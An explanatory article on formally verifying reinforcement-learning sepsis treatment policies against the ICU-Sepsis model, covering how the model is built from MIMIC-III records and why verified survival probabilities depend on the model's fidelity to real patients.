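# Verified Reinforcement Learning Policies in Medicine and the Fidelity of the Models Behind Them

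## What a verified policy is verified against

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program takes an action, receives a new observation and a numerical reward, and over many repetitions adjusts its choices to collect more reward. The method suits problems where people can judge the outcome but not the right decision at each step, as is the case in much of medicine. Researchers have often applied it to sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. Treatments in intensive care include intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) point out in *ICU-Sepsis* that the outcome shows whether the patient survived, but not which doses would have been best.

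Researchers cannot let a half-trained program experiment on intensive-care patients, so they often train and examine such programs on mathematical models of patients. Formal verification, the strictest examination of this kind, proves or exactly computes how the learned treatment rule behaves in the model. How useful the result is for real patients depends on how accurately the model represents them.

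### From treatment decisions to a Markov chain

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. ICU-Sepsis, a public model that Choudhary and colleagues built from the records of about 17,000 patients, has 716 states, nearly all of them clusters of similar patient conditions. Each of its 25 actions combines a fluid dose with a vasopressor dose, and each step lasts four hours.

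A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. It may be a table, or a neural network that takes the patient's measurements as input and returns a dose. Once the policy has fixed every action, the MDP reduces to the induced Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state.

A model checker computes whether, or with what probability, a model satisfies a formally stated property. In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) describe a tool of the same name that connects trained policies to an existing model checker called Storm. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the neural network for its action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this until it has covered every state the policy can reach. Storm then analyses the resulting Markov chain. Neither step changes the trained network.

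The properties are formulas of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for the probabilities of events along a path through the states. The formula ◇ survival, read "eventually survival", holds on a path that reaches survival at some point. The formula ¬organ failure U survival, read "no organ failure until survival", holds on a path that reaches survival without organ failure on the way. P≥0.8(◇ survival) means that the probability of eventual survival is at least 0.8, and P=?(◇ survival) is the query for that probability. Most of the figures that people quote about verified treatment policies are reachability probabilities, which are the probabilities of ever entering a given set of states.

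### A model with four states

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates the format with a toy sepsis model small enough to check by hand.

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a0 | survival with probability 0.3, intermediate state with 0.7 |
| Start | a1 | intermediate state with probability 0.4, death with 0.6 |
| Intermediate | a0 | survival with probability 0.8, death with 0.2 |

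Under the policy that always chooses a0, a patient can survive directly, with probability 0.3, or through the intermediate state, with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The verified survival probability is the sum, 0.86. A policy that begins with a1 has a survival probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so a0 is the best first action and 0.86 is the most that any policy can achieve in this model. The a0 policy therefore satisfies the property P≥0.8(◇ survival). The calculation uses no simulation, so it has no sampling error.

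Suppose the probability of survival from the intermediate state is 0.6 among real patients, rather than the 0.8 in the model. Survival under the same policy is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the property fails, as it would for any true value below about 0.71. The proof is still correct, because it is about the model, in which survival is 0.86.

### The untested "if"

Every result of this sort has the form "if the environment is M, then policy P satisfies property F with probability p". *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) sets this out for MDPs, distinguishing the model, whose probabilities the verifier knows, from the actual environment, whose probabilities are unknown. Model checking gives the probability of F in the model. Anyone treating patients needs the probability of F in the environment, which can be inferred from the model only by assuming that the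 model and the environment agree. In the paper's words, the assurance is "conditioned on the system model being aligned with reality".

Verification researchers do not dispute that their guarantees depend on the model's accuracy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proves safety properties for controllers of physical systems such as cars, and its opening sentence says that verification provides confidence "only if reality matches the verified model". The introductory lecture slides in RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* give students the same warning. The condition is still easy to lose, because people tend to repeat a figure like 0.86 without it.

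The computation does not test the premise. If someone had typed 0.08 instead of 0.8, Storm would have returned an equally exact answer. COOL-MC can also use two models, one in which the policy trains and an MDP on which Storm checks it, and Gross and colleagues state that the tool assumes no formal relation between them. A policy could therefore train in one environment, pass verification in another and be used in a third, the hospital ward.

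Whether a verified property holds in the environment depends on model fidelity, meaning how closely the encoded model matches the environment in the respects that affect that property. Other errors don't change the result. The a0 policy never takes a1, so an error in the probabilities for a1 would leave its survival probability at 0.86, though it might mean that a1 was the better choice. An error can also make the model understate survival. If the true survival probability from the intermediate state were 0.9, overall survival would be 0.93.

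### Four kinds of mismatch

A model of patients can be inaccurate in four ways: wrong probabilities, states that omit something relevant, associations mistaken for effects of treatment, and change over time or between hospitals. A single model can have all four problems. They need different remedies, and more data of the same kind corrects only the wrong probabilities.

A model's transition probabilities can be wrong, as in the example above. In ICU-Sepsis, each one starts as a fraction: the number of times a treatment in a state led to a given next state, divided by the number of times clinicians gave that treatment there. Choudhary and colleagues report that in many states some treatments are too rare for an accurate estimate. Suppose clinicians gave a dose to 20 patients in some state, and the true probability of survival is 0.6. About one time in twenty, chance alone will produce 16 or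 more survivors, giving an estimate of at least 0.8. A model with hundreds of states contains many such estimates, and a learning algorithm that looks for the action with the highest estimated survival will tend to pick actions whose survival was overestimated.

A model whose states omit something relevant can be wrong even when every fraction in it is an accurate average. An MDP assumes that nothing before the current state matters, which is a strong assumption for patients. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) ask whether predicting a patient's response to the next vasopressor dose requires knowing the last dose, the cumulative dose, or each occasion on which the drug was given. Suppose the four-state model's states record none of this history. Patients who reach the intermediate state after a0 survive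 with probability 0.7, those who reach it after a1 survive with probability 0.9, and the records contain equally many of each. The pooled average of 0.8 is correct for the records but wrong for the a0 policy, because all its patients who reach that state do so after a0. The policy's true survival probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79.

A simulator experiment by Oberst and Sontag, described in the review *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), provides evidence that omissions matter. They used a sepsis simulator as the "real" environment and hid the patients' glucose level and diabetes status from the learner. They estimated a model by counting transitions, as one would with hospital records, and learned a policy from it. Their evaluation from the data was optimistic, but the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the full simulator. The review attributes this to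 the hidden factors together with the limited data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the omission.

Omitting a fact from a model is more dangerous when clinicians knew it and acted on it. Sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often, so a model that fails to separate them from less sick patients can make treatment look harmful. In a hypothetical example, one state of a model contains 50 patients in septic shock (a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) and 50 who are not in shock. A vasopressor raises survival from 0.5 to 0.6 in the shock group and from 0.8 to 0.9 in the other. Clinicians give it to 40 of the patients in shock and 10 of the rest. The expected number of survivors is 24 + 9 = 33 among the 50 treated patients and 5 + 32 = 37 among the 50 untreated ones. The model will therefore estimate survival at 0.66 with the drug and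 0.74 without it, although the drug improves survival in both groups. Adding more patients with a similar mix and treatment pattern would not correct this error.

Something similar happens with real records. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) grouped intensive-care data into states by ordinary clustering and examined the 15 states with the most septic shock. Within those states, patients in shock had received much higher vasopressor doses than the other patients, so clinicians were using information that the states did not contain. Liu and colleagues conclude that policies learned from such mixed states are biased towards too little intervention, and they reduced the mixing by choosing the states differently. Gottesman and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem, in which learned policies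 tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high organ failure scores. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured options that hardly anyone had tried. A verifier could calculate such a policy's survival probability in the learned model very precisely without revealing this problem. Better states can account only for causes that were recorded. Missing causes lead to unmeasured confounding, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, judges that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true.

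A model that accurately describes the patients in its data can still be wrong about later patients. ICU-Sepsis is built from admissions between 2001 and 2012. Its transition probabilities are conditional on doses of fluids and vasopressors, so a change in how clinicians dose them need not make the model wrong. But the model has no action for antibiotics, so those probabilities include whatever effect antibiotics had on patients in those years. In March 2026 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign published international guidelines for adults with 46 new recommendations, some of them on antibiotic therapy (HealthDay, 2026, *Guidelines released for management of sepsis in adults, children*). According to ICU Management & Practice (2026), the new guidelines also call for introducing vasopressors earlier. If clinicians follow them, patients will arrive in a given state with a different treatment history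 from those in the old records, and the model's probabilities may no longer hold where the state omits that history.

The evidence here on differences between hospitals is indirect. Sepsis prediction models often fail on outside data, and *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of intensive-care patients with 216,536 stays in total. In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, a model that had done well in internal validation did worse on patients from Amsterdam. These models don't recommend treatment, but a transition probability is also a prediction about patients, and it would be surprising if it held up much better at another hospital.

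### Errors that are not in the model

A verified number can mislead for two further reasons, and improving the model helps with neither.

A badly chosen property is one problem that no amount of patient data will fix. For someone who cares about the condition in which patients survive, verifying only survival is not enough. Suppose the intermediate state in the toy model stands for severe organ failure. Under the a0 policy, the probability of survival is 0.86, but the probability of survival without organ failure is only 0.3, since every other survivor passes through the intermediate state. The gap is also large in the full sepsis model, where Gross computed a best achievable survival probability of 0.8751 and a best probability of 0.4667 for surviving without ever entering a state in the top quarter of organ-failure scores.

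The other is error in analysing the neural network. With a few hundred states, a program can query the network in each one, as COOL-MC does. That is impossible if the property covers a continuous range of inputs, such as every blood pressure within the measurement error of a reading. Verifiers for that case often compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all the outputs the network could produce and some that it could not. A sound method of this kind never certifies an unsafe policy, but it may be too coarse to certify a safe one. Other methods are faster but accept a small probability of error. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports a benchmark on which an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the inputs that lead a network to unsafe actions. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds and covered 90.5 per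 cent of those inputs, with an error of 0.06 per cent. These errors concern only the network, so they would be the same size if the model of the patients were perfect.

### Which methods need a model of the environment

Some verification methods do not need a model of the patients. The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues divides the field into step-wise and multi-step methods, and for the most part only the multi-step methods need such a model.

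Step-wise methods check whether a policy can select an unsafe action for any input in a given region. A clinical property might be that the policy never withholds vasopressors from a patient whose blood pressure is below some limit, whatever the other measurements are. The verifier needs the network, the region and the list of forbidden actions, but no transition probabilities, so none of the four mismatches can falsify the result. However, the result doesn't cover survival or anything else that happens after the dose. Someone, presumably clinicians, must also judge which actions are unsafe.

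Multi-step methods analyse what happens over time, so they need dynamics that are known or can be approximated conservatively. They include model checking of an MDP against a temporal property and reachability analysis, which propagates the set of possible states forward step by step. Safety certificates from control theory are functions whose values show that a system stays within a safe set. They give strong guarantees when an analytic form is available, but a certificate learned from data must itself be verified and requires further modelling assumptions. Any claim that a treatment policy achieves a stated probability of survival is a multi-step claim. Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between assumed and real dynamics among the field's open challenges, and they leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy alone, to the policy together with one environment, or to a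 set of possible environments.

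## Building the decision model from patient records

To verify a treatment policy's survival probability, researchers must first estimate a table of transition probabilities from hospital records. For sepsis, most have followed a method that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018. Their paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Choudhary and colleagues used nearly the same method for ICU-Sepsis and published the finished table, so anyone can run a model checker on it without access to patient data. The table does not record the choices made in building it, several of which change the survival probability that a model checker computes.

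### Choosing the patients

Both models draw on MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions of adults who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 on SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure. They counted an infection as suspected if clinicians had prescribed antibiotics and taken samples for culture within a set time of each other. The earlier of the two marked the onset of sepsis. Each patient's data run from up to 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after it.

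The records start before onset, when clinicians cannot yet tell which patients will meet the criteria. A survival probability computed from the start of these records therefore describes a group that clinicians could identify only afterwards.

Exclusions can also distort the model. Komorowski and colleagues left out patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, because clinicians were no longer trying to keep them alive and a learning algorithm might have copied their decisions. The records apparently did not mark withdrawal directly, so they excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours afterward. This rule also removes patients who came off vasopressors too early and died, while those who came off them and lived stay in the data. The exclusion is reasonable, but it probably makes stopping vasopressors look somewhat safer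 than it was.

*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) made stricter exclusions, keeping only patients who had received glucocorticoids at some point and had at least three daily observations. That left 3,070 patients, of whom 38.6 per cent died. The three-observation minimum excludes everyone who died on the first or second day, so the dataset contains no information about whether treatment on those days prevents early deaths.

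### The length of a step

Within each four-hour block, the AI Clinician averages measurements such as heart rate, adds up quantities such as urine output and the volume of fluid given, and records the highest vasopressor dose.

Averaging measurements over a block of time loses the order of events within it. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 for two hours, a nurse starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 for the next two hours. The block's average is 65. If the model pairs that average with the drug given in the same block, the drug will look like a response to a pressure of 65, which is partly the result of the drug. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) avoids this by pairing each state with the treatment in the following block.

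Four hours became the standard time step largely because later studies copied earlier ones. Of 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps, two used one-hour steps, and one tried both and found that the shorter step significantly changed the learned policy. No one had compared step sizes with everything else held constant, so Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III. They defined fluid doses per hour so that a dose level meant the same at every step size, and tested each policy on data divided into steps of each of the four sizes.

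The results do not settle which time step is best. Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable overall, but only under one of the two training methods, and the confidence intervals mostly overlap. On data cut into four-hour steps, the estimated survival under that method was 94.87 per cent for the one-hour and two-hour policies, 94.92 for the four-hour policy and 94.37 for the eight-hour policy, with intervals about four points wide. The clinicians' figure was 94.09. Sun and Tang represented each patient's state with a neural network that processes the whole history up to that point, so their findings may not carry over to models with clustered states.

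Shorter steps have a drawback too. With more decisions per patient, a new policy has more chances to depart from what clinicians did, so fewer records remain informative about it. For the policies trained by the more stable method, the effective number of test patients behind each estimate was 26 to 50 with one-hour steps and 306 to 341 with eight-hour steps. The evidence supports justifying the choice of step size and trying more than one, though it does not show that four hours is wrong.

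### Measurements and gaps in the record

For each block, the AI Clinician uses 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments received. ICU-Sepsis uses 47. Zhang and colleagues started with 29 candidates and kept the 17 that a regression selected as predictors of death in hospital. This keeps the state small, but it can drop a variable that influenced the clinicians' choice of treatment if it adds little to the other variables' prediction of death. Omitting such a variable can make a treatment look better or worse than it is.

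Intensive-care records have many gaps, since staff measure heart rate continually but order some blood tests once a day or less. Komorowski and colleagues carried the last value forward for a limited time that depended on the variable. They filled the remaining gaps with values from patients with similar measurements, because their clustering algorithm did not accept missing values. Zhang and colleagues excluded patients with more than 30 per cent of values missing. They also carried values forward, then used multiple imputation, a statistical method that predicts each missing value from the other variables.

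After missing values are filled in any of these ways, a value carried forward for hours looks the same in the data as a fresh measurement. A patient whose condition has worsened since the last blood test will appear in the state that matches the old result. A missing test can also be informative, because clinicians tend to order tests when they are worried, and filling the gap removes that information.

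Timing errors can also give a model information too early. MIMIC-III records a laboratory result at the time of sampling, so the AI Clinician had some results before the doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues moved the results of slower tests four hours later in their second dataset, and the estimated value of the policy did not change significantly. That is reassuring about this one problem, though a live system would still have to work with the results available at the time.

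Missing outcomes are harder to correct for than missing vital signs. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) study cases where the chance that an outcome is recorded depends on the outcome itself. For example, patients whose symptoms are getting worse are more likely to skip a quality-of-life questionnaire, so the average recorded score is too high, even among patients with the same state and treatment. Their correction uses the patient's next state as a clue to the missing score, assuming that the next state is related to the score and has no other connection to whether the score was recorded.

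The correction would help little with the AI Clinician, because the outcome is death or survival and no later state can serve as a clue. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose survival status was undocumented. The exclusion causes no bias if documentation was unrelated to survival among similar patients who received similar treatment, but no one can confirm that from the records alone.

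### Grouping conditions into states

A list of 47 numbers almost never repeats exactly, so counting transitions requires grouping similar conditions. Both models use k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with k points, called centroids, assigns every four-hour block to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its blocks, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This produced 750 states in the AI Clinician. ICU-Sepsis has 716 states, of which 713 are clusters and three mark survival, death and the end of the episode.

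The number of clusters is a compromise. Too few clusters would group together patients who need different treatment, while too many would leave too few patients in each for reliable counts. Komorowski and colleagues chose 750 with the help of two statistical criteria that balance fit against complexity, and they did not go above 1,000 because many states would have been nearly empty. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, a study of mechanical ventilation, used the same criteria and defined 650 states from 44 features.

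K-means groups patients by overall similarity across standardised measurements, regardless of which measurements matter for survival or the choice of drug. A small difference in each of ten unimportant variables can outweigh a large difference in blood pressure. States can therefore mix patients in shock with others, a problem Liu and colleagues found in their intensive-care data.

The result also depends on the random starting points. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions of ICU-Sepsis with different seeds, found no significant differences in their properties, and published one. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. Choosing the best of 500 favours models whose policies scored well by chance on the data used for the choice, so the team then tested the selected policy on patients from other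 hospitals.

Komorowski and colleagues tested in one way the Markov assumption that nothing before the current state affects what happens next. If it holds, a patient's chance of leaving a state should not depend on how long they have been in it. The observed durations fitted this pattern well in virtually all states. But the check did not test whether earlier drugs or the patient's previous state affect which state the patient enters next.

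Some researchers avoid clusters. Tsoukalas, Albertson and Tagkopoulos (2015), in *From Data to Optimal Decision Making*, treated the patient's true state as hidden and inferred a probability distribution over possible states. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, describe several other sepsis studies that learned policies directly from continuous measurements. These approaches may lose less information about the patient, but a model checker can analyse a table with 716 states exactly, which partly explains why the verified results for sepsis use ICU-Sepsis.

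### Treatment bins

The AI Clinician has five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, which give 25 combinations. The lowest level is a dose of zero, and the other four divide the non-zero doses in the records into quarters. The boundaries between these quarters are about 50, 180 and 530 millilitres per four hours for fluids. For vasopressors, they are about 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute, after conversion of the different drugs to equivalent doses of norepinephrine. ICU-Sepsis uses similar boundaries.

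A bin can contain very different doses. The top fluid bin includes both 600 millilitres and three litres, and the model predicts the same outcomes for both. If most patients in that bin received about a litre, the estimate mostly describes the effect of a litre. A policy that recommends "the top fluid level" also doesn't specify a volume, so someone has to choose one. Komorowski and colleagues used the median dose in the bin, which is sensible, but the transition probabilities still average over every dose in it.

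Level numbers are not comparable between studies either. Sun and Tang set fluid boundaries they considered clinically relevant, equivalent to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 millilitres per four-hour step. Six hundred millilitres falls in the middle level in their study but in the highest of the AI Clinician's five levels.

Neither model has actions for anything else clinicians do. Komorowski and colleagues explain that including other interventions would have required a much larger dataset. Adding a third treatment with five levels would increase the number of actions from 25 to 125.

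### The outcome

Among the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III patients, 7.4 per cent died in intensive care, 11.3 per cent died in hospital and 18.9 per cent died within 90 days. The survival rate for the same patients is therefore 0.93, 0.89 or 0.81, depending on the period used. Both the AI Clinician and ICU-Sepsis use 90-day mortality. Sun and Tang counted patients as survivors if they were alive at discharge or at the end of the recorded period, which is one reason only 5.9 per cent of their patients were counted as deaths. Survival figures from different models can't be meaningfully compared unless they count deaths over the same period.

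The survival rate is 0.77 in the ICU-Sepsis data and 0.81 in the AI Clinician data, although both datasets cover about 17,000 sepsis patients from one database and count deaths over 90 days. Choudhary and colleagues note that small differences in how researchers query, clean and filter these records lead to slightly different models, and this gap is probably an example.

In the AI Clinician, a patient's record covers 72 hours at most, while the outcome may come weeks later. A patient who is alive when the record ends and dies on day 60 appears in the data to go directly from their last recorded state to death. A step that nominally lasts four hours can therefore represent almost three months of care. The model can represent organ failure only during the recorded days, so a property such as "no organ failure until survival" covers only those days.

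Whether a policy's value is a probability depends on the reward given for each outcome. ICU-Sepsis gives a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discount for delay, so the expected reward is the probability of survival. The AI Clinician gave +100 for survival and −100 for death, and discounted the reward by a factor of 0.99 per step. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained some policies on an equal mixture of mortality and length of stay, so a score of 0.88 on their scale would not mean that 88 per cent of patients survive.

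### From counts to probabilities

The remaining step is mostly counting. Let C(s, a, s′) be the number of times that a patient in state s received treatment a and was in state s′ at the next step, and let C(s, a) be the total number of times clinicians gave a in s. The transition probability in ICU-Sepsis is

p(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a), provided that C(s, a) > τ.

Here τ is the transition threshold, which Choudhary and colleagues set at 20. (One sentence in their paper has "at least" τ, but the formula and the appendix require more than τ.) An action whose count in a state exceeds the threshold is admissible there. They removed states that had no admissible action. For an inadmissible action in any other state, the model uses the plain average over the set A(s) of admissible ones:

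p(s, a, s′) = (1 / |A(s)|) × the sum of p(s, a′, s′) over all a′ in A(s).

A hypothetical state with three treatments shows how this works.

| Treatment | Times given | Next state: stable | Next state: worse | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

With a threshold of 20, A and B are admissible. The probability of dying at the next step is 2/40 = 0.05 with A and 5/25 = 0.2 with B. Treatment C is inadmissible, so the model leaves out its eight survivors and assigns it the average of the probabilities for A and B, which is 0.125. It would assign C the same probability if all eight had died.

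Choudhary and colleagues adopted this rule because much reinforcement learning software requires every action to be available in every state. They considered sending patients to the death state after an inadmissible action, but rejected the idea because most of the algorithms' early improvement would then have come from learning to avoid those actions. Averaging prevents this and leaves the best achievable survival unchanged, since an average cannot exceed the best of the options in it.

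The rule suits a benchmark better than a safety argument. Clinicians may avoid a dose in some state because it is dangerous there, but the model assigns that dose a mix of the outcomes of the doses they do use. A policy that recommends the avoided dose will then receive a respectable survival probability that no evidence supports. In a state with only one admissible action, all 25 actions have identical probabilities, so an optimal policy could choose any of them. The ICU-Sepsis files list the admissible actions, and anyone verifying a policy should check its choices against that list. For a safety claim, sending inadmissible actions to the death state would be more cautious, because a policy would lose survival probability whenever it chose one.

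Even 17,000 patients provide few observations for each combination of state and action. With an average of 13.27 steps per patient, the records contain about 226,000 transitions for 17,900 combinations, or roughly 13 per combination. If clinicians had spread their treatments evenly, hardly any combination would have passed the threshold. The model has admissible actions because clinicians strongly favour certain doses in each state.

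Small counts can also make the model rule out events that do happen. If a next state never followed a treatment in the records, the model gives it probability zero, unless the treatment is inadmissible and takes its values from other treatments. Suppose a treatment actually leads to death at the next step in 10 per cent of cases, and the records contain 21 uses of it. The chance that none of them shows a death at that step is 0.9 to the power of 21, or about 11 per cent. The model would then have no direct path from the treatment to death, and a model checker would report that death cannot occur at the next step.

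### A threshold of 20 or 5

Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions seen fewer than five times, which Choudhary and colleagues describe as a threshold of 5. Choudhary and colleagues raised the threshold to 20, then tested the effect by building a second model from the same records with the threshold at 5 and everything else unchanged.

| Policy | Survival, threshold 20 | Average steps | Survival, threshold 5 | Average steps |
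|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among all actions | 0.78 | 9.45 | 0.74 | 12.6 |
| Clinicians' policy, estimated from the records | 0.78 | 9.22 | 0.77 | 9.8 |
| Best possible policy | 0.88 | 10.99 | 0.96 | 24.8 |

In the patient records, survival was 77 per cent and the average length was 13.27 steps. Lowering the threshold cut deaths under the best policy from 12 per cent to 4 per cent without adding any information about patients.

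Choudhary and colleagues consider 0.96 unreasonably high. They suggest that the optimiser exploits rare actions that happened to end well, such as treatment C in the hypothetical state, which becomes admissible at a threshold of 5 and then has a survival probability of 1. If a treatment's true chance of a good result is 0.77, six good results out of six will occur about one time in five, but 21 out of 21 only about one time in 240. The rest of the table fits their suggestion, because the gain appears only under the optimised policy, the only one chosen for its high estimates. Survival under the random policy and the clinicians' policy hardly changes with the threshold.

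The episodes are also suspiciously long, averaging 24.8 steps, or about 99 hours. If ICU-Sepsis uses the same time window as the AI Clinician, whose extraction code it builds on, no patient's record lasts longer than 72 hours, or 18 steps. The best policy at a threshold of 5 would then keep the average patient in treatment longer than any real patient in the data. This can happen because the model's states do not record how much time has passed and the reward does not fall with delay. Length is only a rough guide, though, since even the clinicians' policy gives shorter episodes in the model than in the records.

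Choudhary and colleagues then tested how far the policies rely on particular actions. They made each admissible action inadmissible with some probability, always leaving at least one per state, and recalculated the existing policies' performance. They repeated this 32 times for each policy in each model. Results varied more in the model with the threshold of 5, as one would expect if its best policy depends on a few exceptional transitions. This is moderate evidence for their explanation, but a policy would be just as fragile if it relied on a few rare treatments that really are excellent. Only data from other patients could distinguish the two cases.

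The comparison also doesn't show that a threshold of 20 is high enough. With 21 observations and a true probability of 0.77, the standard error of the estimate is still about 0.09. A higher threshold would reduce the error in each estimate but remove more treatments, including effective but rarely used ones as well as those that looked good by chance. Anyone who quotes a best survival probability from such a model should report the threshold and how the probability changes with it.

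### What ICU-Sepsis is for

Komorowski and colleagues hoped their system would eventually advise doctors in real time, after clinical trials, but other researchers have disputed the benefit they claimed. Choudhary and colleagues built ICU-Sepsis to compare learning algorithms, and they warn that it "should not be used to draw conclusions that guide medical practice". They note that nobody has tested whether policies learned in it work in other settings.

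Their most specific concern is about vasopressors. Clinicians change these doses gradually because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. A policy based only on the current state may go from a high dose to none within four hours, and ICU-Sepsis cannot represent the harm of the abrupt change. Adding the previous vasopressor level to the state would make this possible, but it would also multiply the number of clusters by up to five and reduce the average count per combination from about 13 to fewer than three.

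## Running the verification and reading its result

The published ICU-Sepsis table is small enough for a model checker to analyse completely, and Gross did so with COOL-MC and Storm. Gross first calculated the best and worst results any policy could achieve in the model, then trained a neural network to choose doses and verified it. The network's survival probability was 0.8751, the highest any policy can reach in the model. This match is good evidence that the training worked, but much weaker evidence about treatment, because Gross used the model's own solution to train the network.

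### Encoding and labels

Storm reads models in a language called PRISM, in which each command gives a state, an action and the probabilities of the next states. For action a0 in the start state of the four-state example, the command is `[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2)`.

In the sepsis model, Gross encoded each state as a single number. Writing out all 47 clinical measurements for every state produces files of several gigabytes, and model checkers run out of memory before they can load them. COOL-MC stores the measurements separately, and when the network has to choose a dose, it looks up the 47 values at the centroid of the patient's cluster and passes them to the network.

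Gross also added an artificial starting state, which leads to each clinical state with a probability equal to its frequency among newly admitted patients. A probability computed from this starting state is therefore an average over all incoming patients, which can hide poor outcomes in some groups. COOL-MC could compute survival separately for patients who arrive with severe organ failure, for example, but the study reports only the average.

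A state's number doesn't show whether the patient's organs are failing, so Storm needs labels to check any property about organ failure. COOL-MC labels a state "high SOFA" if its organ-failure score is in the top quarter. Similar rules mark high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and low blood pressure. These cut-offs are relative and may not match the limits clinicians use. The study's property named "unavoidable septic shock" only means reaching a state in the top quarter for SOFA and the bottom quarter for blood pressure. The labels also depend on cluster averages, so some patients in an unlabelled state will have had scores above the cut-off.

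### What any policy could achieve

Storm then calculated the extreme values of several probabilities over all possible policies.

| Event in the model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without entering a high-SOFA state | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Entering a state with high SOFA and high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Entering a high-SOFA state | 0.4428 | not reported |
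| Entering a low-blood-pressure state | 0.5274 | not reported |
| Death without entering a high-SOFA state | 0.0504 | not reported |

Simulation could not produce this table, because even after a thousand policies had been simulated, an untested one might do better. The highest survival probability agrees with the 0.88 that Choudhary and colleagues had calculated separately, so Gross probably encoded the published model correctly. Each value comes from a separate optimisation, so there may be no single policy that achieves several of them at once.

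Gross interprets the lowest values as deterioration that no treatment can prevent. But some patients are already in a high-SOFA state when their record begins, and the 0.4428 includes them. The query P=?(X high_sofa) would give their share by computing the probability that the first clinical state has the high-SOFA label.

A property that covers only the avoidance of high-SOFA states can count deaths as successes. The policy that best avoids these states keeps 1 − 0.4428 = 0.5572 of patients out of them, but at most 0.4667 of patients can survive without entering one. If every episode ends in survival or death, at least 0.09 of all patients under this policy must have died before their organ-failure score got that high. A property meant to avoid organ failure should therefore also require survival, as the second row of the table does.

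The values that Gross calls "hard bounds" hold only for treatments that clinicians gave more than 20 times in the state concerned. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their model is "limited to simulating reasonable treatments". The worst case of 0.633 assumes that a policy picks the worst of the common treatments at every step. Withholding fluids from patients who nearly always received them could be far worse, but the model has no estimate of that. The upper bound also leaves out any effective treatments that clinicians rarely used, and it rises to 0.96 if the transition threshold is 5.

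### Training under a shield

Storm can output the best policy as a table with an action for each numbered state. Gross still trained a network, partly because such a table is useless outside the model it came from, and partly because solving larger models exactly becomes infeasible. A network also takes clinical measurements as input, so researchers can examine which measurements affect its decisions.

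Gross first used behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy an expert's decisions, with Storm's best policy as the expert. The network had four layers of 512 neurons and went through the policy's decisions 65 times, learning to choose the same action from the 47 measurements. Gross then continued training for 25,000 simulated episodes with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and added a shield.

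A shield replaces a policy's action when a model marks it as unsafe. It could be permissive, for example by blocking only actions with a high risk of immediate death. Gross's shield was much stricter. At each step, if the network's choice was not among the actions that are optimal for survival in the model, the shield replaced it with a random one of those actions. The network therefore experienced only optimal treatment during this phase, according to the model.

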